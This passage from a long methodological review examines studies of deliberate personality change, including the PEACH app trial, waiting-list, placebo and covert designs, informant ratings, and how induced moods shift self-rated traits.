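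One of their results makes that comparison seem worthwhile. Undergraduate assistants judged which trait each task was meant to change, and for emotional stability tasks they agreed with the researchers only 42% of the time. Doing something enjoyable with friends, for instance, could easily pass for an extraversion task. Yet completing emotional stability tasks predicted increases only in emotional stability. If sociable behaviour makes people more extraverted regardless of why they do it, we might expect extraversion to have risen a little too. Perhaps too few of the tasks were sociable for this to show up. But the students doing the tasks may also have raised their ratings mainly on the trait they believed they were working on.

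### The PEACH smartphone trial

A much larger experiment used random assignment and also asked other people what they had noticed about the participants. In *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021) tested a smartphone app called PEACH ("personality coach") on 1,523 adults. Each participant chose one trait to increase or decrease. The most popular goals were to become less neurotic, more conscientious or more extraverted.

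For three months, a chatbot in the app sent participants information, tasks and encouragement. The trial's protocol, *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change* (Stieger, Nißen and colleagues, 2018), also lists if-then plans, reflection exercises and feedback on progress. The researchers excluded people who were having psychotherapy or showed signs of a mental disorder. They planned to let two thirds of the participants start at once and put the rest on a four-week waiting list. People on the list answered the same weekly questionnaires and then received the same programme.

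Participants who started at once reported greater changes than those on the waiting list. Self-ratings rose by d = 0.52 among people who wanted to increase a trait and fell by d = 0.58 among those who wanted to decrease one. The changes were still there three months after the programme ended.

People on the waiting list were just as keen to change and filled in the same questionnaires, so neither motivation nor practice at answering can explain the difference between the groups. But they knew their coaching hadn't started and had less reason to expect any change yet, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the coaching from the effect of expecting it to work. After the first month everyone was using the app, so there was no untreated group to compare with at the end of the programme or at the follow-up.

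Reports from friends, relatives and partners are the trial's best evidence that more than self-image had changed. They saw an increase of d = 0.35 in people who wanted more of a trait and a decrease of 0.22 in people who wanted less of one, though the decrease was not statistically significant. The second group consisted mostly of people trying to become less neurotic, and Hudson and colleagues note that emotional stability is one of the hardest traits to observe in someone else. Friends may not notice that someone worries less at night, so the weaker result doesn't necessarily mean that the person imagined the change.

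Some informants may have known which trait the participant was trying to change. According to the protocol, one of the app's techniques is to recruit a "change team" of friends and relatives who know about the goal and offer support. A sister who has spent three months encouraging her brother to be more outgoing isn't an impartial judge of whether he has succeeded. Informants who didn't know the chosen trait would give stronger evidence.

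Allemand and colleagues describe two later analyses of the trial. In one, some facets of a trait changed more than others; sociability, for example, rose more than the other facets of extraversion. The other analysis followed people up after a year. Those who had wanted to become more extraverted or conscientious had kept their gains, and those who had wanted to become less neurotic had improved further. However, the people who responded to the follow-up were less neurotic and more conscientious than those who had dropped out, so they may be an unusually successful group.

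### How much people change on average

Haehner, Wright and Bleidorn (2024), in *A systematic review of volitional personality change research*, combined the results of seven studies of such programmes, including the PEACH trial. Scores moved in the desired direction by an average of 0.22 standard deviations between the start and end of a programme. The 95% interval runs from 0.005 to 0.433, so the true average could be almost nothing or twice the estimate. Haehner and colleagues also give estimates for each trait:

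| Trait | Number of effect sizes | Average change in the desired direction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3 | 0.38 | 0.08 to 0.68 |
| Neuroticism | 4 | 0.33 | −0.17 to 0.83 |
| Conscientiousness | 8 | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.57 |
| Openness | 5 | 0.21 | −0.47 to 0.88 |
| Agreeableness | 6 | 0.15 | −0.23 to 0.52 |

Only the intervals for extraversion and conscientiousness exclude zero, and the extraversion estimate rests on three results. The average change across all traits was larger at follow-up, at 0.37, than at the end of the programmes. Most of this apparent growth comes from comparing different sets of studies, because the studies with a follow-up already averaged a larger change, 0.31, when their programmes ended.

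Haehner and colleagues compare the 0.22 with two estimates of how much people change over three months without a programme. The estimates are 0.04 for ordinary change with age and 0.14 for people who strongly want to change. On the face of it, wanting to change more than triples the ordinary rate, and a programme adds about half as much again.

Comparing 0.04 with 0.14 exaggerates the effect of wanting to change, because the two estimates come from different kinds of study. The 0.04 is an extrapolation from studies that measured people about four years apart on average. The 0.14 comes from studies that followed people for 16 weeks, and it applies to those whose wish to change was one standard deviation stronger than average. Based on the figures that Haehner and colleagues used, people in the same studies with an average wish to change gained about 0.08 over three months. A strong wish therefore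 added about 0.06, though for two of the five traits it was associated with slightly smaller gains.

The gap between 0.14 and 0.22 is also uncertain because the 0.22 is a before-and-after difference, with no control group's change subtracted. Michael Grosz, who reviewed Haehner's paper for the journal, also questioned whether the estimates were on the same scale, since the programme effects were changes divided by the standard deviation of people's changes. If scores before and after a programme correlate at 0.7, 0.22 on that scale is only about 0.17 standard deviations of the scores themselves. The advantage over people who strongly wanted to change but had no programme would then be about 0.03. The interval around the original estimate is so wide that the real advantage could be several times larger or zero.

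### Testing the step from states to traits

If the theory is right, practice should change people's states, and the people whose states change most should also change most in the trait. Allemand and colleagues tested the first prediction in 679 PEACH users who wanted to become more emotionally stable, conscientious or extraverted. At the end of each week for 11 weeks, users rated how they had behaved and felt, and how much they had practised new behaviour, gained insight into themselves and drawn on their strengths.

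The states changed as intended. On a five-point scale, emotional stability rose by 0.54 points, conscientiousness by 0.42 and extraversion by 0.30 in the groups working on them. Allemand and colleagues report these as effect sizes of 1.19, 1.03 and 0.82, which aren't comparable with the 0.52 for trait ratings. They divided by the standard deviation of stable differences between people, which leaves out week-to-week variation.

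The researchers then compared each person's weeks with one another. After a week with more practice, insight and use of strengths than usual, users reported slightly higher levels of the state they were working on (a standardised coefficient of 0.07). The coefficient was 0.11 for extraversion, 0.08 for emotional stability and a non-significant 0.04 for conscientiousness. Higher states in one week did not predict more practice or insight in the next.

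The theory predicts this order of events, and lasting differences between people can't explain it, because each person is compared with themselves. A good spell at work or in a relationship still could, if it made people feel first that they were making progress and then, a week later, calmer. The study also can't show that practice was the part of the coaching that worked. Users' ratings of practice, insight and strengths correlated at about 0.9, so they seem to have been rating how the coaching was going overall.

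*Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly in older and younger adults* (Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues, 2025) tested the second prediction. The 165 participants, aged 19 to 78, met in small groups for two hours a week over eight weeks. The first half of the course dealt with stress and emotions, and the second half with social skills. They also had daily tasks, such as planned conversations and written reflections. They rated their recent states every week on scales such as "stressed" to "relaxed", and filled in a trait inventory before, during and after the course.

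They also took an Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words. If someone sorts faster when "me" and "calm" share a response than when "others" and "calm" do, they presumably associate calmness with themselves. Adjusting reaction times to please an experimenter is harder than ticking a higher number, so the test is a partial check on demand characteristics.

States and inventory scores rose for both traits, and older participants gained as much as younger ones. On the inventory's five-point scale, emotional stability went from about 2.9 to between 3.2 and 3.3, and extraversion from 3.2 to 3.4. Küchler and colleagues also found that the inventory had measurement invariance, which makes it less likely that participants had merely come to read the items differently. The results for individual participants gave the theory much less support:

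| Trait | Did people whose weekly states rose more also gain more on the inventory? | Did they also gain more on the reaction-time test? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | Yes (0.37, interval 0.19 to 0.67) | No clear link (0.02, interval −0.06 to 0.12) |
| Extraversion | No clear link (0.01, interval −0.24 to 0.29) | No clear link (0.01, interval −0.94 to 0.30) |

The one link found is between two sets of self-ratings with similar content, so temporarily feeling relaxed could raise both. The ratings also cover the same eight weeks, so the result doesn't show that states changed first. The intervals for extraversion are wide, so a real link could have gone undetected.

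On the reaction-time test, average emotional stability did not change. Participants may have changed only how they described themselves, or automatic associations may need more than eight weeks of practice to shift. The test also measured emotional stability less reliably than extraversion. Extraversion did rise on the test during the first four weeks, which is harder to explain as compliance. The course had a waiting-list group, but Küchler and colleagues did not use it in this analysis, so they can't tell how much of any change would have happened without the course.

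Küchler and colleagues predicted that extraverted states would rise faster in the second half of the course, when the sessions turned to social skills, but they found no clear difference between the halves. On the inventory, extraversion rose by 0.16 in the first half and 0.07 in the second. Participants may have rated themselves as more sociable because they felt better in general. Or they may have been practising social skills from the start, since a weekly meeting with a group of strangers gives people plenty of chances to talk, even when the session is about stress.

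## Placebo, waiting-list and covert designs that test for expectation effects

A woman who becomes more extraverted during an eight-week course may have learned something from it. She may also have expected to change, joined at a low point in her life, or had a good spring for unrelated reasons. Researchers try to separate these explanations by comparing participants with a control group, and the type of control group determines which explanations they can rule out.

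### What each control group removes

If the different influences simply add up, the average change in a group's scores is:

change = specific effect + effect of taking part and expecting change + regression to the mean + effect of time

The specific effect comes from the ingredient under test, such as practising conversations with strangers. People who take part also get attention, regular questions about themselves and a reason to expect improvement. Someone who expects to become calmer may really worry less, or may only rate the worry items lower. Regression to the mean is larger when people sign up because they are unusually unhappy with themselves. The effect of time is the change that people in general undergo over the same period.

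Trait scores can change considerably over time without any intervention. In *Personality stability and change across the academic semester*, students rated themselves in weeks 2–3 of the semester and again in weeks 8–9. Their conscientiousness fell from 3.52 to 3.28 on a five-point scale (d = −0.42). The questions were about the past week, so this may have been a change in state rather than trait. Even so, a conscientiousness programme that halved such a fall would look harmful if scores were compared only before and after it.

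The hypothetical figures below show what different control groups would reveal about the same programme, in standard deviations.

| Group | Time | Regression to the mean | Taking part and expecting change | Specific effect | Total change | Programme's advantage over this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 | |
| Placebo control | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
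| Waiting-list control | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| People who never signed up | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Only the placebo control isolates the specific effect, and only if people believe in the placebo as much as in the real programme. Assuming that the waiting list has no expectation effect is a simplification. People who have just signed up to change may start without help, which makes the programme look worse than it is, or they may put off changing until their coaching begins, which makes it look better.

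### A waiting list that improved too

People can close the gap between their actual and ideal selves either by changing themselves or by lowering their ideal. In *What explains personality change intervention effects?*, Krämer, Hopwood and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote two three-month online programmes, one for self-improvement and one for self-acceptance, and randomly assigned people to them. Their three studies included 2,094 participants aged 18 to 75.

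In the first study, with about 700 people, both programmes narrowed the gap between people's current and ideal selves, and in both groups the change was in how people described their current selves. On a five-point scale, extraversion rose by 0.14 points with self-improvement and 0.16 with self-acceptance, while neuroticism fell by 0.21 and 0.18. Ideal extraversion stayed at about 3.9 in both groups. So a programme meant to help people accept themselves changed their self-described traits about as much as one meant to change those traits. It seems more likely that something common to both programmes caused the changes than that each worked in its own way.

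The second study added a waiting list. Each figure below is the change in a group's mean score over the first three months, divided by the standard deviation of that group's scores at the start. The means come from Krämer and colleagues' supplement.

| Trait | Self-improvement | Self-acceptance | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −0.22 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Extraversion | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
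| Conscientiousness | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Agreeableness | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Openness | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

People on the waiting list, who had received nothing, changed almost as much as those in the programmes, and none of the differences in change was significant. Well-being followed the same pattern, though less closely. Self-esteem rose by 0.33 points with self-improvement, 0.28 with self-acceptance and 0.21 on the waiting list.

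The programmes may still have had a modest benefit. Neuroticism fell by 0.07 standard deviations more in the self-improvement group than in the waiting-list group. If scores three months apart correlate at 0.7 to 0.8, a rough 95% interval for that difference runs from slightly below zero to about 0.2. But about two thirds of the fall in neuroticism also occurred without the programmes, and anyone who had only the first study would have credited them with the whole change.

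The supplement contains another reason for doubt. If practice changes traits, people who practise more should change more, as students who completed more tasks did in the study by Hudson, Briley and colleagues. Krämer and colleagues asked people in the self-improvement groups how often they had worked on themselves, and tested whether their answers predicted change in each of the five traits in both studies. All ten estimates were in the expected direction, but only two were significant.

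### How recruitment can produce change

In their third study, Krämer and colleagues examined why people on a waiting list might improve by comparing three versions of a control group, each with about 175 people. The table gives the averages at the first and second measurements.

| Control group | Neuroticism | Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.19 → 3.13 | 2.83 → 2.89 | 3.33 → 3.42 | 2.75 → 2.94 |
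| 2 | 3.26 → 3.10 | 2.92 → 3.00 | 3.36 → 3.45 | 2.62 → 2.87 |
| 3 | 3.03 → 3.04 | 3.07 → 3.03 | 3.54 → 3.58 | 2.94 → 2.95 |

Group 3 started out less neurotic, more extraverted and more satisfied with life than the other two groups, and it hardly changed. Krämer and colleagues concluded that presenting a study to recruits as a personality-change programme may attract people who are dissatisfied with themselves, and may lead them to expect improvement or to report what they think the researchers want.

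An advertisement affects both who signs up and what they expect, so the study's results don't show how much each effect contributed. Researchers could separate the two by recruiting everyone with the same neutral advertisement and then telling a random half that a personality-change programme will follow. Both halves would contain the same sort of people, so any difference in their later scores would come from expectation.

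The third study does make one other explanation less likely, which is that thinking about the gap between their current and ideal selves prompted people to change. Participants in the first two studies rated both selves. In the third, only group 1 rated its ideal self, yet group 2 changed at least as much on most measures.

### Why PEACH did better than its waiting list

PEACH users, by contrast, changed more than people on the app's waiting list. The most obvious difference between the two studies is the length of the wait, which was one month in PEACH and three in Krämer's study. If Krämer's waiting group improved at a steady rate, its neuroticism would have fallen by only about 0.05 standard deviations in the first month. People who know their coaching starts in four weeks also have little reason to start working on themselves without it.

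A long wait doesn't always bring improvement. *Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention* describes a 12-week trial in people with multiple sclerosis and healthy older adults. Conscientiousness rose by d = 0.93 in participants who received the app and coaching, and did not change significantly in those on the waiting list. But only 44 of the 60 participants finished, so a rise as small as the one on Krämer's waiting list would probably have gone undetected.

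The two studies also measured different things. In PEACH, the main result was the change in the one trait each person had chosen. The averages from Krämer's study cover everyone's scores on every trait, including traits that people had little wish to change. Allemand and colleagues report that about a quarter of PEACH users chose to increase extraversion. If a quarter of a group gains 0.5 standard deviations and nobody else changes, the average gain is about 0.13. A programme that helped people with their chosen trait could therefore have looked weak in Krämer's averages. This may help explain the small differences between Krämer's groups, but it can't explain why the waiting group improved.

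Recruitment probably explains less of the difference. Both studies attracted people who wanted to change, but PEACH excluded those with signs of a mental disorder, so it may have had fewer participants at a temporary low point.

Drop-out makes PEACH's three-month results less certain. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* reports that 552 of the 1,523 people who filled in the first questionnaire (36%) also filled in the one at the end. In Krämer's second study, about 85% answered after three months. People who feel that an app is working are presumably more likely to keep using it, so those who finished PEACH may have been unusually successful.

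PEACH's waiting list controlled for time and regression to the mean only in the first month, so its three-month gain of 0.52 includes two more months of both. Subtracting the change of 0.09 to 0.15 in Krämer's waiting group would still leave most of that gain, even though people who choose a trait to work on may well start unusually low on it and so regress more than average. Much of the rest could come from participants expecting the coaching to help.

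### A programme compared with a placebo

*Can personality be deliberately changed?* reports a preregistered trial with 3,434 adults that included a waiting list and a placebo control. For eight weeks, people in the training group worked online on a character strength of their choice (a trait most people regard as good, such as kindness or curiosity). The researchers measured strengths as both states and traits, along with the Big Five.

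| Outcome | Training against placebo | Training against waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| States of the chosen strength | Larger increase | Larger increase |
| Trait level of the chosen strength, self-rated | Similar increase | Larger increase |
| Extraversion and agreeableness | Similar increase | Larger increase |
| Neuroticism | Similar decrease | Larger decrease |
| Trait level of the chosen strength, rated by informants | No difference | No difference |

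Compared with a waiting list, training a strength raised that strength, made people more extraverted and agreeable, and lowered their neuroticism. The placebo produced similar changes in all of these traits, so without it the researchers would have attributed the changes to the training. They suggest that some of the effects may come from taking part in any structured activity.

The trial was large enough to detect a small difference between training and placebo. If the three groups were equally large and half of the participants dropped out, it would still have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations. It could have missed a smaller effect specific to the training.

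The results don't fit well with the theory that repeated states turn into a trait. Training raised states more than the placebo did, so under the theory it should also have raised the trait more. Eight weeks may be too short, or the difference in states may have been too small to produce a difference in the trait. The difference in states may also have been partly a reporting effect. People who have spent a week trying to be curious know what they were practising, and may remember more moments of curiosity without having had more.

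The changes can still be real when a placebo works as well as the training. Setting aside time each week to think about themselves might make people a little calmer and more sociable, whatever they think about. If the placebo task was writing about early memories, for instance, the writing could have its own effects. The comparison shows that practising the chosen strength was not necessary for the changes in self-rated traits.

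Drug researchers can leave one substance out of a tablet and keep everything else the same. Küchler and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this with a psychological programme, because it may be impossible to restrict people to one part of it, such as reflection. They also point out that different treatments may share their most powerful ingredients, so comparing them would show only small differences.

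*Volitional Personality Development* (Asselmann, Allemand and colleagues, 2026) lists among its priorities more randomised trials with active controls, in which the control group is also given something to do. It also calls for long follow-ups and for outcomes that combine self-ratings with informant reports and observed behaviour. Its 22 authors include people who ran PEACH and people who ran Krämer's studies.

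### Hiding the aim from participants

In a covert design, participants do the real tasks without being told what the tasks are for. If they don't know that a task is supposed to make them more conscientious, they have no reason to exaggerate when answering questions about their conscientiousness.

Nathan Hudson, a psychologist at Southern Methodist University in Dallas, used a covert design in one of two four-month studies published in 2021. SMU's *Which personality traits can be improved without personal motivation* describes both. In the first, Hudson randomly assigned 175 students to work on either conscientiousness or emotional stability, and they picked tasks for that trait from a list. In the second, more than 400 students chose a trait, but a random half received tasks for a trait they had not chosen, without being told. All of them filled in a 44-item Big Five inventory before and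 after the tasks.

Students who completed more conscientiousness tasks, such as tidying a desk or writing a to-do list, became more conscientious by their own ratings, even when they hadn't chosen the trait and didn't know the tasks targeted it. Emotional stability tasks either had no effect on students who hadn't chosen that trait or made them less stable. According to the abstract of Hudson's paper, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Which Personality Traits Can Be Improved Without Personal Motivation?*, emotional stability improved only in students who had both chosen it and received effective tasks for it.

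Hudson's first study assigned participants at random to the trait they worked on, which removes one source of bias. In most programmes, the people working on conscientiousness are those who wanted to be more conscientious, and they might have improved anyway.

Hiding the aim was also meant to remove demand characteristics, but it could do so only if students didn't guess the aim. Students asked to clean a desk could easily guess that the task was meant to make them more conscientious. The aim of emotional stability tasks is much less obvious, as assistants found when they tried to match tasks to traits in the earlier study by Hudson, Briley and colleagues. Hudson found that hidden conscientiousness tasks seemed to work and hidden emotional stability tasks did not, which is what would happen if students simply raised their ratings on whatever trait they thought they were working on.

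Two other results count against that explanation. Students assigned to emotional stability in the first study presumably knew which trait they were working on, yet their ratings didn't improve either. In the second study, some students who chose emotional stability received tasks for a different trait. Like people who take a placebo, they wanted to become calmer and had good reason to expect that their tasks would help. If expectation were enough, their emotional stability should have risen, and apparently it did not. But they may have lost faith in the tasks if tidying and planning seemed to have little to do with feeling calmer.

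In *Dr. Nathan Hudson discusses his new research on personality change* (2021), the psychologist reports that conscientious behaviour made students more conscientious whether or not they had chosen to work on that trait, but merely "going through the motions" of being emotionally stable did not work. Hudson suggests that the difference lies in the traits themselves. People who clean a room without wanting to still end up with a clean room, whereas writing in a journal to feel less angry may work only for someone who wants to feel less angry. He calls this a hunch, and the studies did not test it separately.

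Other problems would remain even if the study had hidden its aim perfectly. Like the earlier study, it did not randomise how many tasks each student completed, and completing tasks on time is itself conscientious behaviour. Students who coped well with the semester might both finish more tasks and avoid the fall in conscientiousness that other students show during term.

Covert tasks can also change people's answers to particular questions without changing the whole trait. A student who has tidied her desk every week for months can truthfully rate herself as more organised, even if she is no more punctual or hard-working.

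### Telling participants what the researchers expect

Researchers can also test for demand characteristics by creating them on purpose. If people adjust their self-ratings to please researchers, the ratings should change more when they hear that the researchers expect change. *When and Why the Self-Concept Changes in Response to Self-Relevant Feedback* (Brotzeller, 2026) reports two such experiments, carried out with Mario Gollwitzer on 957 people in total.

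In the first, 592 people rated how good they were at estimating weights, guessed the weights of 12 objects and animals from photographs, learned what percentage they had got right, and rated themselves again. Beforehand, the researchers told some of them that the study tested whether people adjust their view of themselves to feedback, told others that it tested whether people do not adjust it, and told the rest nothing about a hypothesis.

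Ratings moved by an average of 14.1 points out of 100 in people told that change was expected, 15.5 in those told that it was not, and 16.6 in those told nothing. The differences were not significant (p = .23), and the group told that change was expected moved least, which is the opposite of what compliance would produce.

The instructions had not worked very well, though. Of the 200 people who were told that no change was expected, 133 still believed that the researchers expected one. Orne had predicted this problem, writing that measuring people before and after a treatment reveals the hypothesis to them.

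In the second experiment, Brotzeller and Gollwitzer explained the hypothesis at greater length. They told 365 participants either that self-ratings change more when feedback differs more from people's view of themselves, or that feedback makes no difference however surprising it is. This time most participants took in the message. Participants then studied a photograph for 45 seconds, answered 13 questions about it and received a score for visual memory. More surprising scores led to larger changes in self-ratings, and the relationship was about equally strong in both groups. For someone whose score was about as surprising as average, being told to expect change altered its size by −0.3 points (95% interval −1.8 to 1.3), compared with an average change of 9.3.

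One result suggested compliance. Among people who said they very much wanted to confirm the hypothesis, ratings changed more when the researchers had predicted change, while among those who wanted to refute it, ratings changed less. Very few people felt that strongly, so the estimate is uncertain.

These experiments make it less likely that politeness towards researchers explains large changes in self-ratings, but they are less reassuring about programmes in which people try to change their own traits. Someone who has just scored 40% on a memory test can base a self-rating on that score, but participants in a coaching programme get no objective score for extraversion. People also have little reason to care whether their estimate of their own visual memory has changed, but after three months of daily exercises they may badly want to believe the effort was worthwhile. Such hopes could affect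 their answers far more than anything a researcher says, and Brotzeller and Gollwitzer did not vary them.

### What friends and relatives can correct

Ratings by friends and relatives avoid several of these problems. An informant doesn't share the participant's passing mood or need to justify months of effort. If a participant starts judging "outgoing" by a stricter standard, a friend who rates the same item probably won't. When informants and participants report the same change, as they did for PEACH users who wanted more of a trait, it is less likely that only the participants' self-descriptions changed.

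Informants who know about the goal, as some in PEACH may have, can still share the participant's expectations. Participants also usually choose their own informants, and probably choose people who wish them well.

Informants also cannot tell what caused a change, even when they are right that it happened. A participant who started the programme at a low point may be visibly more cheerful three months later, and friends will notice whether or not the programme helped. To separate the programme's effect from changes that would have happened anyway, researchers need informants for the control group as well. PEACH had no untreated group after the first month, so changes that informants saw later may partly reflect time and regression to the mean.

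In the trial with 3,434 adults, informants saw no difference between the training, placebo and waiting-list groups in the strengths that participants had chosen. The training and placebo groups rated themselves as having gained more than the waiting-list group did. Perhaps only their descriptions of themselves had changed, or perhaps the informants missed a real change. An informant's impression of someone may rest on years of acquaintance, so eight weeks of slightly kinder or more curious behaviour may do little to alter it. Much of that behaviour may also happen at work or among other friends. A null result from informants is therefore weaker evidence against change than a positive result is for it, provided that the informants don't know who received the programme.

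Neuroticism is hard for others to observe, so participants' own answers may measure it better than other people's ratings, despite their biases. For extraversion and conscientiousness, researchers could record behaviour instead, which would avoid bias from the participant's hopes and from informants' memories of the participant's past behaviour. Strangers who don't know which group someone was in could count how often that person speaks in a group discussion, and university records would show whether a student had started handing in essays on time.

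## Induced moods and instructions to act out a trait

Brief mood procedures, such as showing someone ten minutes of a sad film, are a useful test of personality inventories because nobody expects them to change personality. If trait scores move after the film, they can move without any change in the trait. Improved mood may also have moved scores in studies of therapy and coaching, where participants often felt better by the end.

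Other researchers have asked people to act like extraverts, for ten minutes or for a week. People can do this whatever their personality, so these experiments show some effects of extraverted behaviour in people who are not extraverts.

### Sentences, music, films and memories

Emmett Velten published one of the first systematic procedures for inducing moods in 1968. Participants read 60 short sentences and try to feel the mood each suggests. Marcusson-Clavertz, Kjell and colleagues (2019), in *Online validation of combined mood induction procedures*, give as examples "I have too many bad things in my life" for a sad mood and "Utah is the Beehive State" for a neutral one. The Utah sentence is a poor control because, unlike the sad one, it doesn't make people think about themselves. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues therefore wrote neutral sentences about the reader, such as "I buy groceries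 just like everyone else". Mood changes did not differ significantly between people who read these and people who read plain facts.

Researchers also use music, films and memories. To induce sadness, they often play Barber's *Adagio for Strings* or show the scene in *The Lion King* in which Simba finds his father dead. The review *Emotional impact of using different sensory modalities for autobiographical activation* describes an experiment in which participants wrote for up to ten minutes, in as much vivid detail as they could, about an event that had made them happy, serene, angry or sad. Many experiments combine several of these methods.

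Mood inductions have large effects on reported mood. *The manipulation of affect* (Joseph, Chan and colleagues, 2020) combined 874 samples, totalling 53,509 participants, and found an average effect of 1.32 standard deviations. Bad moods are easier to produce than good ones. *Inducing Positive Affect and Orientations to Happiness* (Mageras, McGinn and Quigley, 2026) gives the averages from that analysis as 1.59 for bad moods and 0.91 for good ones. For good moods, films, recalled events and facial expressions had effects above 0.90, while jokes, and music played without instructions to feel a mood, had effects below 0.50.

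Many people don't respond, however. According to Clark's *On the induction of depressed mood in the laboratory* (1983), 30% to 50% of people don't respond to Velten's sentences. When Mageras and colleagues showed short film clips to 166 people online, happiness rose by only d = 0.43, and a sizeable proportion reported no increase.

A neutral mood is hard to produce. In *Duration of mood effects following a Japanese version of the mood induction task*, Monno, Nawa and Yamagishi (2024) asked Japanese students to read 60 sentences, relate each one to their own memories and listen to music. On a 100-point scale, happiness fell by 17 points in the sad group and by 23 points in a group that read neutral sentences, apparently because the neutral group's music, "Neptune" from Holst's *The Planets*, was gloomy. When the researchers replaced it with recordings of crickets or a street near a school,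 happiness still fell by 8 points. The problem was milder in a study by Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues, where the happy groups gained 0.87 points more cheerfulness than the neutral groups on a five-point scale, but 0.25 of those points came from the neutral groups becoming less cheerful.

The moods also fade quickly. Monno and colleagues measured mood again after the students had solved 18 puzzles. The induction had raised sadness in the sad group by 12 points, but it was now within one point of its starting level. The puzzles may also have affected mood, since every group, including the one that had read happy sentences, was less happy after them than at the start. *Toward a multiple method view of mood induction* reports that moods lasted longer, up to 35 minutes, with a modified Velten procedure that gave them time to develop. Either way, a participant has time to fill in a personality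 inventory before the mood has gone.

### Whether people feel the mood or only report it

People who have just read Velten's 60 gloomy sentences, with instructions to feel gloomy, can easily guess what to answer when the experimenter asks how sad they are. Buchwald, Strack and Coyne raised this problem, known as demand characteristics, in 1981. The meta-analysis gives some reason to share their worry, because film clips had their largest effects when experimenters also told people to feel the emotion.

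Finegan and Seligman (1995), in *In defense of the Velten mood introduction procedure*, tested the objection that participants simply report the mood the experimenter asks for. They gave two groups Velten's neutral sentences, but told one group to feel a good mood and the other a bad mood. If the objection were right, these groups should have differed, but they did not differ from each other or from a group that read the neutral sentences in the ordinary way. Only Velten's happy and sad sentences produced differences in depression, anxiety and hostility.

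Other experiments suggest that instructions can be enough. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues describe one in which people who were only instructed to feel anxious or sad changed about as much as those who were also given sentences, music or both. Each group had 15 people, though, so the experiment could have detected only very large differences. In their own experiment with 445 people, participants watched a four-minute film clip and then listened to four minutes of music while either reading sentences or keeping their eyes closed. The sentences did not detectably increase cheerfulness, and sadness, if anything, rose more without them.

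These findings can be reconciled if instructions work by prompting people to imagine sad things. People can do this with their eyes closed, but they have little chance to while reading facts about Utah. The sadness would then be real, even though the experimenter supplied no sad material.

Critics have also shown that people can simulate a changed mood when asked to. Defenders reply that this doesn't show that people pretend when nobody has asked them to. That seems right, but it leaves open how many do. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues adjusted for scores on a questionnaire about the wish to look good, and the effects on mood remained. This doesn't rule out pretending, because a participant who wants to look good would probably hide her sadness, whereas one who wants to help the experimenter would exaggerate it.

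Other measures are more informative than ratings. Velten's happy group wrote more words per minute and talked more without prompting. Clark concludes that the procedure imitates natural low mood on a wide range of measures, some of them hard to fake. But such effects don't always appear. Robinson and colleagues found that people in an induced good or bad mood made more mistakes on difficult puzzles, and Monno and colleagues later could not reproduce this.

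Aquili and Lim (2026), in *Sentiment analysis and PANAS*, put 95 people in a happy or sad mood online and compared their mood ratings with software scores of how positive or negative their short free-text answers were. Both measures detected the change in mood. The text scores were more sensitive than ratings of positive feelings, but not than ratings of negative ones. This is a fairly weak reply to the demand objection, because a participant who wants to please can choose gloomy words as easily as gloomy ratings. But it does show that the change isn't confined to how people use rating scales.

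Taken together, the evidence favours real moods, probably with some exaggeration in the ratings.

### Trait ratings from people in a good or bad mood

Querengässer and Schindler (2014), in *Sad but true?*, tested whether a person's mood changes their answers about their personality "in general". The 98 German participants, mostly psychology students, visited the laboratory twice, about a month apart. In one session they watched a ten-minute film, then spent three minutes imagining happy or sad scenes from their own lives while matching music played. The sad film was an excerpt from *Philadelphia*, and the happy one showed a divided family reuniting after the fall of the Berlin Wall. In the other session they watched a film about people with extraordinary skills and thought briefly about their own strengths and weaknesses. The researchers randomized the order of the sessions. Both times, participants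 filled in a 60-item Big Five inventory and were told to describe their personality as accurately as possible.

The table shows how much the average scores differed from those in the neutral session. Each score is the sum of 12 answers on a seven-point scale.

| Trait | After sadness (53 people) | After happiness (45 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | +3.78 | −0.53 |
| Extraversion | −1.36 | +1.40 |
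| Agreeableness | −1.17 | +0.38 |
| Openness | −0.50 | −0.29 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.74 | +0.05 |

Sadness raised neuroticism scores by 0.34 of their standard deviation (95% interval 0.18 to 0.50). This is slightly larger than the 0.28 drop in neuroticism among the Zurich psychotherapy patients over six months. Sadness also lowered extraversion by 0.13 and agreeableness by 0.14. Querengässer and Schindler found no significant effect of happiness on any of these three traits.

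There is convincing evidence that sadness changed neuroticism more than happiness did. The data are compatible with happiness lowering neuroticism by up to about 2.5 points, which is less than sadness raised it. There is no convincing evidence of such a difference for extraversion. Happiness raised extraversion by as much as sadness lowered it, and only the fall was significant because the sad group was larger and its members' changes varied less.

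Querengässer and Schindler suggest that most people are already fairly happy, so a happy film may not take them far from their usual mood. Their manipulation check can't rule this out because they didn't ask either group how it felt before the film. Afterward, the happy group rated its happiness at 4.4 out of 6 and the sad group rated its sadness at 4.1. Joseph and colleagues' finding that good moods are harder to induce fits this explanation.

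Participants may have raised their neuroticism scores to please the researchers. Querengässer and Schindler doubt this, because participants would have needed to know the hypothesis and the inventory well, and because pretence would not explain why only sadness had significant effects. But many psychology students know what neuroticism is, and these students had just answered a question about how sad they felt. Connecting sadness with items about feeling low also takes less insight than connecting happiness with agreeableness, so pretence could still explain why only sadness had significant effects.

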